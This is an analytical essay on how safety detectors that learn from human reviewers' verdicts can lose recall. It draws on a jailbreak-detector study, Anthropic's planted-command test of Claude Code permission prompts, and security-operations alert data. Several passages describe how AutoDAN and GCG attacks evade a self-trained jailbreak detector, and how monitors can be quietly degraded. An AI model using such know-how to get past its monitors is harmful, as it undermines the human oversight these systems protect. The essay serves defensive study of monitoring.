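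A model's measured errors can shrink simply because the model produced the data it is measured against. This happened in a simulation that used linear regression on 2,000 artificial items. With probability p, the simulation replaced an item's true value with a random value near the model's prediction, and s set how widely those values scattered. When it replaced every value with the exact prediction (p = 1, s = 0), the measured errors shrank towards zero. When it replaced every value but with a wide scatter (p = 1, s = 3), the errors grew. When it replaced only a tenth of the values (p = 0.1, s = 0.9), the distribution of errors hardly changed.

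The loop stayed nearly stable when 90% of the data were independent of the model, which is encouraging, but there is no reason to expect that 90% would be enough elsewhere. The experiments used only artificial data, linear models that predict a number, and simulated users who followed the predictions at a constant rate. The theorem also describes the limit after infinitely many steps, and doesn't give a date by which a yes-or-no detector will fail.

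### When reviewers approve by default

In the intensive-care simulation, every wrong label was "died", so the model flagged more and more patients. By contrast, a safety detector's reviewers approve most of what it flags. When they wrongly approve something dangerous, it goes into the training data as safe, so the detector learns to flag fewer dangers and its recall falls.

In 2022, Adam and colleagues noted that their results hold symmetrically if false negatives, rather than false positives, change the labels. The false-negative case fits dangers that the detector missed and that are labeled safe by default in the training data, such as card frauds that nobody disputes. A wrong approval is a little different, because the detector was right and the reviewer overruled it, but it also leaves a danger labeled "safe".

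Scepticism also has the opposite effect on a safety detector. Doctors who doubted the intensive-care model protected it from its own errors, but reviewers who doubt a detector create wrong labels when they dismiss real alerts. Their doubt is often reasonable, because most of the detector's alerts are false.

Medicine has a partial parallel. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how acting on a model's correct warning can make the warning look wrong. For example, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will drop, staff give fluids, and the drop never happens, so the record looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) simulated this by adding successful treatments to the records of patients whom a published model had flagged. The measured AUC fell significantly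 although the model hadn't changed, which could lead a hospital to update or abandon a model that works. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* concludes that if the hospital does replace the model, the new risk scores will be miscalibrated, meaning they won't match the true risks.

The parallel is partial because the treatment prevented the harm, whereas a dangerous command is still dangerous after someone approves it. Fybish and Susnjak use "outcome feedback loop" for cases like the medical one, where the decision changes the outcome, which then becomes training data.

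A small formula illustrates how wrong approvals could add up. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. Let c be the share of flagged dangers that reviewers catch. Let k be the share of wrong approvals that the detector absorbs, meaning that it stops flagging dangers of that kind. Each round of review and retraining then changes recall as follows:

new recall = old recall × (1 − k(1 − c))

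A detector with 83% recall, like Claude Code's classifier in Anthropic's March 2026 figures, flags 83 of 100 dangerous actions. If reviewers reject 13.6% of those, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, they wrongly approve about 72. With k = 0.1, retraining on those approvals makes the detector stop flagging about 7 of the 72 actions, and recall falls to 76%. The table shows recall after ten rounds for three values of k. The middle row uses the 60% rejection rate from the experiment on actions that overstepped a user's request.

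| Flagged dangers that reviewers catch | k = 0.01 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 76% | 34% | 4% |
| 60% | 80% | 55% | 23% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The result depends heavily on k, which is a guess here and would vary with how the detector uses verdicts. If an exclusion matches the dangerous action exactly, k is 1 for that action.

The operator might not notice the decline. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous actions in a million, reviewers approve 97% of harmless alerts, and the detector absorbs a tenth of those approvals too. After ten rounds with k = 0.1 and the least careful reviewers, the number of alerts falls from about 4,800 to 1,800, and true precision rises slightly, from 17% to 19%. Reviewers still reject about 5% of alerts, the same share as at the start. The operator sees 63% fewer alerts and apparently unchanged precision, but the number of missed dangerous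 actions has risen from 170 to about 660.

The formula leaves out everything that could restore recall, such as correct rejections that teach the detector new dangers, or audits of unflagged items. Suppose that in each round the operator finds a share g of the missed dangers some other way and successfully trains the detector on them. Recall holds steady when the gains equal the losses:

g × (1 − recall) = k(1 − c) × recall

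To hold recall at 83% with k = 0.1, the operator would have to find 42% of the missed dangers every round if reviewers catch 13.6% of the flagged dangers, but only 5% if reviewers catch 90%. The formula assumes that reviewers' catch rate, c, stays fixed, although real reviewers may get better or worse as the alerts change.

### A detector that improved on its own labels

Retraining a detector on its own labels can also keep it accurate. Piet and colleagues found that a jailbreak detector that was never retrained missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also tested a detector that retrained itself. People labelled the first month of prompts. After that, the detector labelled each week's prompts, added them to all the earlier data, and retrained as if its labels were correct.

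The researchers set each version's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without retraining, the detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. With weekly retraining on its own labels, it missed 0.3%, the same as with retraining on correct human labels for every prompt.

Retraining the detector each week on its own labels worked mainly because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new attacks were similar enough to earlier ones that the previous week's detector labelled nearly all of them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next small change. The dataset may have made this easier by repeating templates. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of just 76 templates from a jailbreak-sharing website, each use with a different harmful request.

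The labels were also much better than those in a typical review loop. The detector labelled every prompt, not only the ones it flagged. Jailbreaks made up about one prompt in six, so at the reported error rates, more than 99% of its "harmful" labels would be right. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, half of those labels would be wrong at the same error rates. Piet and colleagues didn't test the method at such a low base rate.

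Even with the favourable data, self-training failed when the researchers weakened the set-up. When the detector started from one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained itself weekly, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, against 0.2% with human labels. With the same one-week start but retraining only every two months, it missed 4.5%, no better than a detector that never retrained. Weekly retraining also lost its benefit when the detector started from a full month of human labels but retrained only on the half of the data it was least sure about. The researchers attribute this to poisoning by the detector's own mistakes, which are more common among uncertain cases.

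Sudden change was a bigger problem. The researchers tried two attacks that were absent from the data, AutoDAN and GCG, which automatically search for text that defeats a model's safety training. The self-trained detector caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful output. If it had kept retraining, it would have labelled most such attacks as safe and learned from those labels. A separate monitor, which removed the harmful request from a suspicious prompt and tested whether the remaining text got the model to comply with other harmful requests, caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts.

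The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An adaptive attacker could switch methods faster than weekly retraining can follow, or deliberately submit prompts that the detector would mislabel and then learn from.

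## Experiments on how well people review repeated alerts

In a simulation, the researcher chooses what share of dangers reviewers catch, but the share real reviewers catch depends on how many prompts they have already answered, how rare real threats are, and what a machine has suggested. A wrong approval can have at least four causes, though people who run security systems tend to call all of them alert fatigue.

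| Cause | What brings it on | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Long or heavy work | Rest, or fewer alerts |
| Habituation | The same prompt, over and over | A prompt that looks different |
| Prevalence effect | Few real threats among the items reviewed | More real threats among them |
| Automation bias | A machine's suggestion | Deciding before seeing the suggestion |

These causes often occur together, but they should produce different labeling errors. A tired reviewer probably makes mistakes on all kinds of items, and a model trained on many verdicts can average some of these out. Habituation causes mistakes on dangerous items that look routine, and rarity causes them on the most unusual threats. When a reviewer defers to a detector, the detector is retrained on its own errors.

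### Warnings that people stop seeing

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. According to the usual theory, the brain builds a model of a warning the first time a person sees it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. When a later warning matches, the person relies on the stored model and pays less attention to the screen. The comparison is unconscious, so people may not notice that they have stopped reading.

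Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed this process over time. In their first experiment, participants viewed security warnings in a brain scanner on each day of a working week while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. As people habituate to an image, their brain activity in response to it weakens and their eyes pause on it less often. Participants' attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

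Some of the warnings changed appearance between showings, by adding a symbol, turning red, jiggling or zooming in. Attention to these fell much less than attention to the warnings that stayed the same. This is good evidence of habituation rather than tiredness, since tiredness would have reduced attention to both kinds equally.

In the second experiment, which lasted three weeks, participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. They heeded the warnings substantially less over time, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings kept changing. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's summary of the research, reports a 20% benefit from varying the warnings.

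Of the earlier studies that Vance and colleagues review, one from 2013 tested the task most like answering an agent's permission prompts. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online workers the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds. Another research group found that people remembered their answers to earlier warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk was different.

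*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who have grown used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. A coding agent may show a request to list some files and a request to delete a server's branches in the same box with the same buttons. A programmer could therefore become habituated to dangerous requests before ever seeing one.

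### Threats too rare to expect

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking at images with nothing wrong in them. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this problem in the laboratory by varying how often the images people searched contained a target. They found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone has raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40% in such experiments.

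When real threats are rare, most alerts are false, however good the reviewer is. The rarity also makes the reviewer more likely to miss each real threat, which is known as the prevalence effect.

Psychologists split performance on such tasks into two numbers. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports, and F the share of target-free displays in which they wrongly report one. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. Then

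sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion measures how much evidence they need before reporting one. Suppose someone catches 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of the other displays. Their d′ is 2.56 and their criterion is 0. If targets become rare and the criterion rises to 0.9 while d′ stays the same, they catch only 65% of targets, but their false alarm rate drops to about 1.5%.

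The new criterion reduces total errors. Among 1,000 displays with 10 targets, the old criterion gives 1 miss and 99 false alarms (100 errors), and the new one gives 3 or 4 misses and about 15 false alarms (about 18 errors). A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore let more threats through, which is a worse outcome if one miss does more harm than dozens of false alarms.

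Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of these comparisons, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays in the low-prevalence condition. Rarity shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because the most extreme results came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

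The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct. These experiments may therefore overestimate the effect for jobs where people don't learn the outcome right away. A programmer who approves an agent's commands is somewhere in between, because nobody grades the approval, but the command runs and usually nothing bad happens.

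Without feedback, rarity can also push judgements the other way. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time, they respond to a shrinking category by widening it to include borderline cases. Caruso and colleagues note that this hasn't appeared reliably in visual search, but judging an alert may be more like sorting than searching. If this happens in alert review, reviewers would start rejecting harmless actions they used to approve, and the meaning of the label "harmful" would drift even if the threats and the detector stayed the same.

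Experts also show the low-prevalence effect at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners as well as radiologists among the professionals affected, and adds that the effect has been hard to reduce.

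How rare each kind of threat is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, reviewers' verdicts could be accurate on average but least accurate for the unusual attacks that a detector has had the least chance to learn.

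### Which prevalence a reviewer faces

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the prevalence effect with email. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, although each person in that group saw only three, so individual scores are not very informative. The researchers describe a "prevalence paradox" in which, as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to fall for the ones that remain.

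That paradox applies to people who handle what a filter lets through. People who review alerts see only what the detector flagged, so the prevalence they face is the detector's precision. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who approves every command by hand sees a dangerous one once in 1,000 prompts. If the same programmer reviewed only alerts with 17% precision, about one in six would be dangerous. Raising precision should therefore improve reviewers' verdicts as well as save them time. The fraud investigators in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study found real fraud in most of their alerts, so their job was easier in this respect than that of most people who review safety alerts.

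A reviewer's misses can reinforce the effect. Someone who expects few threats searches less thoroughly, so they find fewer and come to believe threats are even rarer.

### Tired, bored or finished too soon

People get worse at long monitoring tasks even when they aren't physically tired, so fatigue is hard to separate from boredom. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe two other explanations for missed rare targets. The first is that people sometimes press the usual button before they can stop themselves. Letting them correct their last answer reduces the misses, but they still miss rare targets more often than common ones (the prevalence effect). The second is that people stop searching early. Eye tracking suggests that in most misses, the person gave up before looking at the target. Giving up early is usually a good strategy when targets are rare, because "nothing there" is nearly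 always the right answer.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested mind wandering as another possible explanation for why people miss rare targets. They analysed data from 60 people, who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. The researchers followed a quarter of the displays with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants missed a larger share of the Ts when they were rare, as is usual. But once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the T's rarity added little to their predictions of who would miss it.

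The researchers don't conclude that mind wandering fully explains the misses, and one pattern in their data supports that caution. The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on the 90% of displays without one. If boredom were causing the misses, people should have reported more mind wandering on those displays too. Perhaps finding a T reminded people that they had been concentrating, so that misses affected the reports of mind wandering as well as the other way round.

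*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) varied the amount of email and the rarity of phishing, first separately and then together. More email made the task seem harder to participants, and lowered their accuracy when half the messages were phishing. Participants' sensitivity was lower when phishing was rare, contrary to the pooled results from visual search. This disagreement is hard to interpret because participants, though overconfident, detected phishing at close to chance level throughout.

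### Deferring to which machine?

Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The visual-search experiments don't measure automation bias because no machine in them recommends an answer.

When a detector flags a coding agent's command as dangerous, a user who defers to the agent approves the command, while one who defers to the detector rejects it. The simulated doctors in intensive care deferred to the detector. Under manual approval, no detector has flagged the command, so the only suggestion the programmer sees is the agent's.

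### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest direct test of how people answer an agent's permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

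The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, and Claude Code's classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how often both stopped a command, only the testers did, only the classifier did, or neither did.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
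| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a weak backup for the classifier. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through. About 16 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

The top row matters more for a detector that learns from verdicts. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier had correctly blocked, so if their verdicts had become training labels, most of those commands would have been labeled "safe". But the testers didn't know that a classifier had blocked them. A reviewer who sees a command as an alert, with a reason attached, might look harder or might defer to the detector, which in this case would have been more accurate than the testers' verdicts.

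Detection also fell during the sessions. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation, fatigue and a growing expectation that every prompt is harmless, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. The early and late groups were also different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when that command appeared. If the timing depended on the session's pace, people who click quickly could be overrepresented in the late group.

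Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, before it had much chance to wear them down. If everyone had kept up that rate, the overall miss rate would have been 83% instead of 86%, so most of the misses need another explanation. The testers may not have recognised the danger, may not have cared what happened in a test environment, or may have arrived with habits from years of clicking through other software.

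Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, which would help to choose between these explanations. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users do of prompts overall, their d′ would be about 0.8. At that sensitivity, they would have had to reject about two thirds of harmless prompts to match the classifier's 89%. Telling such reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore produce many false rejections. They would need a better way of recognising danger, such as a clearer prompt or some training. Programmers who approve an agent's commands rarely get training like that of airport screeners, who train on computers when they start and regularly afterwards. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes both the initial and the recurrent training as necessary for good detection.

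The size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they risked nothing by approving a deletion, and they could reasonably assume that the study's organisers had made the environment safe. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic, which designed the comparison, was also arguing for turning its classifier on by default. The 13.6% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply generally, since participants in the earlier experiment on permission policies rejected 60% of actions that overstepped the user's request.

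In addition to the experiment, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database without an explicit request, versus 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a mode that drew many flags for trivial reasons would look safer.

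### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic grants that most everyday prompts are probably routine, but argues that a 97% approval rate still suggests many users click through by reflex.

A 97% approval rate is poor evidence of rubber-stamping by itself. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands approves 99.9% of prompts, and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. The observed rate is lower than both because people also reject commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a wrong file or a change of mind. Users reject about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, and at this base rate at most one of those can be dangerous.

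An average over prompts also hides differences between people. A few heavy users might approve everything while many others read carefully. About half of active users have already exempted some commands from prompting, which presumably removes many of the most routine ones from the count. The remaining prompts may deserve more scrutiny than the word "routine" suggests.

Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans, the outlines Claude presents before starting a piece of work. Users reject 39% of plans, which is evidence against explaining the 97% approval rate for prompts by saying that users simply defer to the agent. If they did, they would accept its plans too. But a plan gives users much more to disagree with, and they often reject one just because they want a different approach. A coding agent whose individual commands deserved rejection 39% of the time would be close to useless. We would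 expect this contrast if users read plans but ignore prompts, and also if they read both and find less wrong with the prompts.

The planted-command test has limits, but it is much better evidence than the approval rate, because only a test with known answers can separate careful approval from rubber-stamping. It shows that many people approve a clearly dangerous command when it appears in a familiar approval box, but it doesn't measure how many of the 97% of everyday approvals are careless.

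### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Professional analysts do better than the testers when they have time, tools and plenty of real threats to find. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes an experiment at a security operations centre (a team that monitors an organisation's networks for attacks) in German-speaking Europe. In April 2025, 12 of its analysts judged six cases built from real alarms the centre had received some weeks earlier. They had their normal tools and 30 minutes in total. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

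The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms according to the study's answer key, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 attempts (79%). That is far above the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, but a third of the cases were real threats and everyone knew the exercise was about judging alarms.

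The explanations were much worse. Of the 57 explanations analysts gave for correct verdicts, only 22 (39%) identified the actual cause. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered an alarm about their ordinary traffic. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some of the others confirmed that it had just felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's database of machines.

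The 39% probably understates what the analysts knew. They had only five minutes per case, couldn't consult colleagues as they normally would, and may have understood some cases but described them badly. The graders also wanted explanations that would be useful to another analyst, so "everything is normal" failed even when it was true. The analysts' 83% accuracy is also uncertain, because the answer key may be wrong about an alarm on Windows connectivity checks. The paper's summary lists it as false, but a footnote classifies it as true because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, accuracy falls to 75%.

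A model usually receives a reviewer's verdict as a single label, "harmful" or "safe", without the reason. A correct verdict reached for a wrong reason therefore does no damage as a training example, but the same reason does damage when it leads the reviewer to wrong verdicts on other cases.

In one of the six cases, the company's own vulnerability scanner had been probing machines on the network, which looks much like an intruder searching for a way in. Eight analysts explained the alert correctly, using details such as the scanner's identity. In a hypothetical year with 100 such scans, 95 come from the company's scanner and 5 from a machine that an intruder has taken over. An analyst who checks the source gets all 100 right, while one who believes that scans from inside the network are always harmless gets 95 right. The two give identical verdicts until the intruder arrives, so measuring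 their accuracy before then cannot distinguish them. After that, a model trained on the second analyst's verdicts learns to treat the intruder's scans as safe too.

Collecting more verdicts won't correct reviewers' errors if the reviewers share the same mistaken belief. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large training set, but a shared rule of thumb produces a consistent pattern that a model readily learns.

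Some explanations in the study also point to automation bias. For one of the real threats, Moosmann and colleagues found analysts who had only repeated the alert's name or pasted in the monitoring system's output. Another participant's explanation was "action was prevented, it is OK". A reviewer who copies the machine's verdict also copies its mistakes, so retraining on such labels amounts to letting the detector label its own data. That worked for Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector only while attacks changed slowly.

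The reason for a verdict matters most when the verdict becomes an exclusion or a written rule, because someone then has to decide what it covers. An analyst who knows why the scanner's alarm was false can exempt that one machine during its scheduled scans, but one who thinks internal scans are harmless may exempt them all. The intruder's scan will then never produce an alert.

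## Measurements from security operations centres

Some security operations centres (SOCs) belong to the organisation whose networks they monitor, and others are outside firms that monitor many customers. Their records show what reviewers face in ordinary work, when nobody has a list of correct answers to check decisions against.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual route of an alert. A junior analyst looks at it and closes it or escalates it to a more senior analyst, who works out which machines are affected. The senior analyst can block the activity, deactivate an account or pass the case up again. Closing an alert counts as an approval, but escalating it is a weaker signal than a rejection, because it may only mean that the junior analyst couldn't rule out an attack.

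Analysts also have reasons to favour raising alarms or closing cases. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) quotes an engineer at an outsourced SOC who said most analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer. But some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close.

### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a SOC of nine people. Researchers elsewhere can use parts of its network, so legitimate connections can come from anywhere in the world, which makes attacks harder to pick out than on a closed company network.

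The centre averaged about 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. A botnet's scans in early 2018 and later improvements to the detection rules probably explain part of the drop. In the second period, an automatic system also blocked addresses that matched well-known attack patterns. It handled 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for people. Checking each of these for just one minute would take about 230 hours a day, so the nine staff can't have examined most of them individually.

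Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the second period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack, which got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% figure in support of Axelsson's argument about base rates, but it is a precision, meaning the share of alerts, not of all activity, that came from successful attacks. It also depends heavily on one incident. In November 2021, an attacker got in through a database account that had no password, then used the server to attack other networks. That intrusion produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks. Without it, the share would be 13 in 14.4 million, or about one in a million.

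### Correct alerts about harmless activity

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches what the detector was built to find but has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided not to update. At the supercomputing centre, the largest group (2.7 million alerts) came from outside security firms that the centre had asked to test its defences. Another 1.4 million mostly came from websites that the centre hosted for partner organisations.

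The 49% includes about 2.6 million notices that the logging system had failed, which hardly fit the definition of a benign trigger. Without them, benign triggers would make up roughly 31% of the alerts. But Yang and colleagues counted only cases with clear evidence, so the unknown alerts may include many more benign triggers.

The activity behind a benign trigger is harmless, so it is a false positive in the sense used so far. The person who wrote the rule could fairly say that it worked. This disagreement makes a large difference to the detector's apparent precision:

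| What counts as a correct alert | Precision |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks only | 0.01% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 27% |
| Any correct match, including benign triggers | 76% |

The alerts are the same in all three rows, and the unknown ones could raise any of these figures.

The ambiguity matters even more when verdicts retrain the detector. An analyst may close an alert as a "false positive" for several reasons, and each calls for a different change:

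| What the analyst found | Suitable change |
|---|---|
| The rule misread ordinary traffic | Correct the rule |
| The company's own scanner was at work | Exempt that scanner |
| The company has accepted an old version of Java for now | Exempt that machine until the software is replaced |
| A real attack failed | Keep detecting it, perhaps at a lower priority |

A model that receives the same label in all four cases learns to play down all four patterns, including the attack. But labelling every attempt and benign trigger "harmful" makes the model raise more unnecessary alerts, as Yang and colleagues point out. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a SOC, found that rules that don't separate successful attacks from failed ones cause significantly more work for analysts.

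Some cases fit neither description well. One SOC that Alahmadi and colleagues visited had a customer that apparently sold fold-down "drop tables". "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule matched the words correctly, but they weren't part of a database command.

Two of the centre's analysts went through every alert category with the researchers to identify causes, but a quarter of the alerts still had no clear explanation. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking. Benign triggers also made up 39% of the alerts that the blocking system handled, so a model that used those blocks as "harmful" labels would have learned from wrong labels in those cases.

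A failed attack can also be followed by a successful one. About a month before the database intrusion, the same attacker scanned the network on five different days and set off five alerts. The scanned machines included the server that the attacker later broke into.

### Why two interview studies disagree

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of a SOC's alarms that are false positives. Others gave very different figures. In the researchers' survey of 20 practitioners, one said 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

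The researchers also interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs and concluded that the 99% were mostly benign triggers. This conclusion is plausible, since an incident responder at another SOC said benign triggers were very common, and the Illinois data also support it. But nobody sorted the lead analyst's own alarms to check.

Kokulu and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion three years earlier. Of the 18 SOC analysts and managers they interviewed, 15 said false positives were not a major issue. (They write in the introduction that none of the 18 considered false positives a major issue, which doesn't match their results.) A more common complaint was that SOC staff couldn't see all the devices on the networks they were protecting.

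Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups meant different things by "false positive". Kokulu and colleagues defined it as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious. Someone who counts benign triggers as correct alerts might report few false positives, even if most of their alerts need no action. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues also used a narrow definition (detecting a security event when there wasn't one), and 14 of the 20 respondents still agreed that their tools frequently did this.

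The studies also asked about different things. A SOC can have many false positives without finding them a major problem, especially if it keeps removing them. All of Kokulu and colleagues' participants said they corrected false positives by hand as they came up, which they called tuning. One manager said they could eliminate every false positive, but would then miss some real attacks. So when a SOC has few complaints about its alerts, its detector may be very good or its staff may have silenced too much, and we can't tell which from interviews.

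Different workplaces may also have contributed. Most of Kokulu and colleagues' participants worked in-house, while five of the seven SOCs in the later study served outside customers, whose networks analysts know less well. Seniority probably mattered less, since only two of the ten managers and one of the eight analysts in the earlier study called false positives a major issue.

An analyst's verdict on an alert often depends on what they know about the network. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst had been misled by a drop in traffic on Fridays at a customer with a different working week. The alerts contained none of this information. Two identical alerts can therefore deserve opposite verdicts, and a model trained only on the alerts can't learn to tell them apart.

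### How AACT learns from analysts' verdicts

AACT, the alert-sorting system that Turcotte and colleagues built at the security company Sophos, partly avoids this by using each customer's history. It is also one of the few such systems with results from daily use. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from working security operations centres.

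Sophos analysts watch many customers' networks. When an alert looks like a real threat, they place it in an investigation, a file that gathers everything about one security event, and send the file to the customer with suggested remedies. AACT predicts whether analysts will do this with a given alert. Its most important input is the investigation rate, which is the share of similar, recently handled alerts that analysts placed in an investigation.

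"Similar" can mean that the alerts report the same kind of behaviour, or that they name the same user, machine or address at the same customer. Suppose an alert reports an unusual login. Over the past month, analysts investigated one of the customer's 50 alerts of this kind (2%), but they investigated three of the last four alerts that named this user (75%). AACT uses both rates, along with the rate for this kind of alert across all customers and the time since this customer's last alert of this kind.

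A model made of many decision trees uses these inputs to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate an alert. AACT closes alerts below a threshold probability before any analyst sees them and ranks the rest for review. The operator chooses the threshold based on how many misses it will accept.

The rates for the individual customer had the most influence on the predictions, so AACT largely repeats analysts' recent decisions for that customer. This works well for recurring alerts, such as those a company's own scanner keeps setting off. It is riskier for alerts with no history. If analysts haven't dealt with any similar alerts, AACT sets the rate to zero, which is also the rate for a kind of alert that analysts always close. The model can distinguish the two cases only by using its other inputs, such as how recently the customer had an alert of this kind.

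Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36% and say that customers heard about threats noticeably sooner.

### What the 1.36% measures

The saving in work is clear, but the miss rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the analysts' verdicts. At Sophos, an alert that doesn't go into an investigation is immediately labelled "benign". Alerts in an investigation are generally labelled later, after someone has reviewed the case and dealt with the threat. "Harmful" verdicts therefore get a second review that "benign" ones don't. A benign trigger, a failed attack and an intrusion that a tired analyst overlooked can all be labelled "benign".

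Sophos checks AACT's closures by sending analysts a sample of the alerts the system would otherwise have closed. It uses their verdicts to measure the miss rate and as new training examples. All other alerts that AACT closes stay out of the training data, so the model isn't trained directly on its own decisions. This shows that a busy SOC can audit alerts its detector classifies as harmless.

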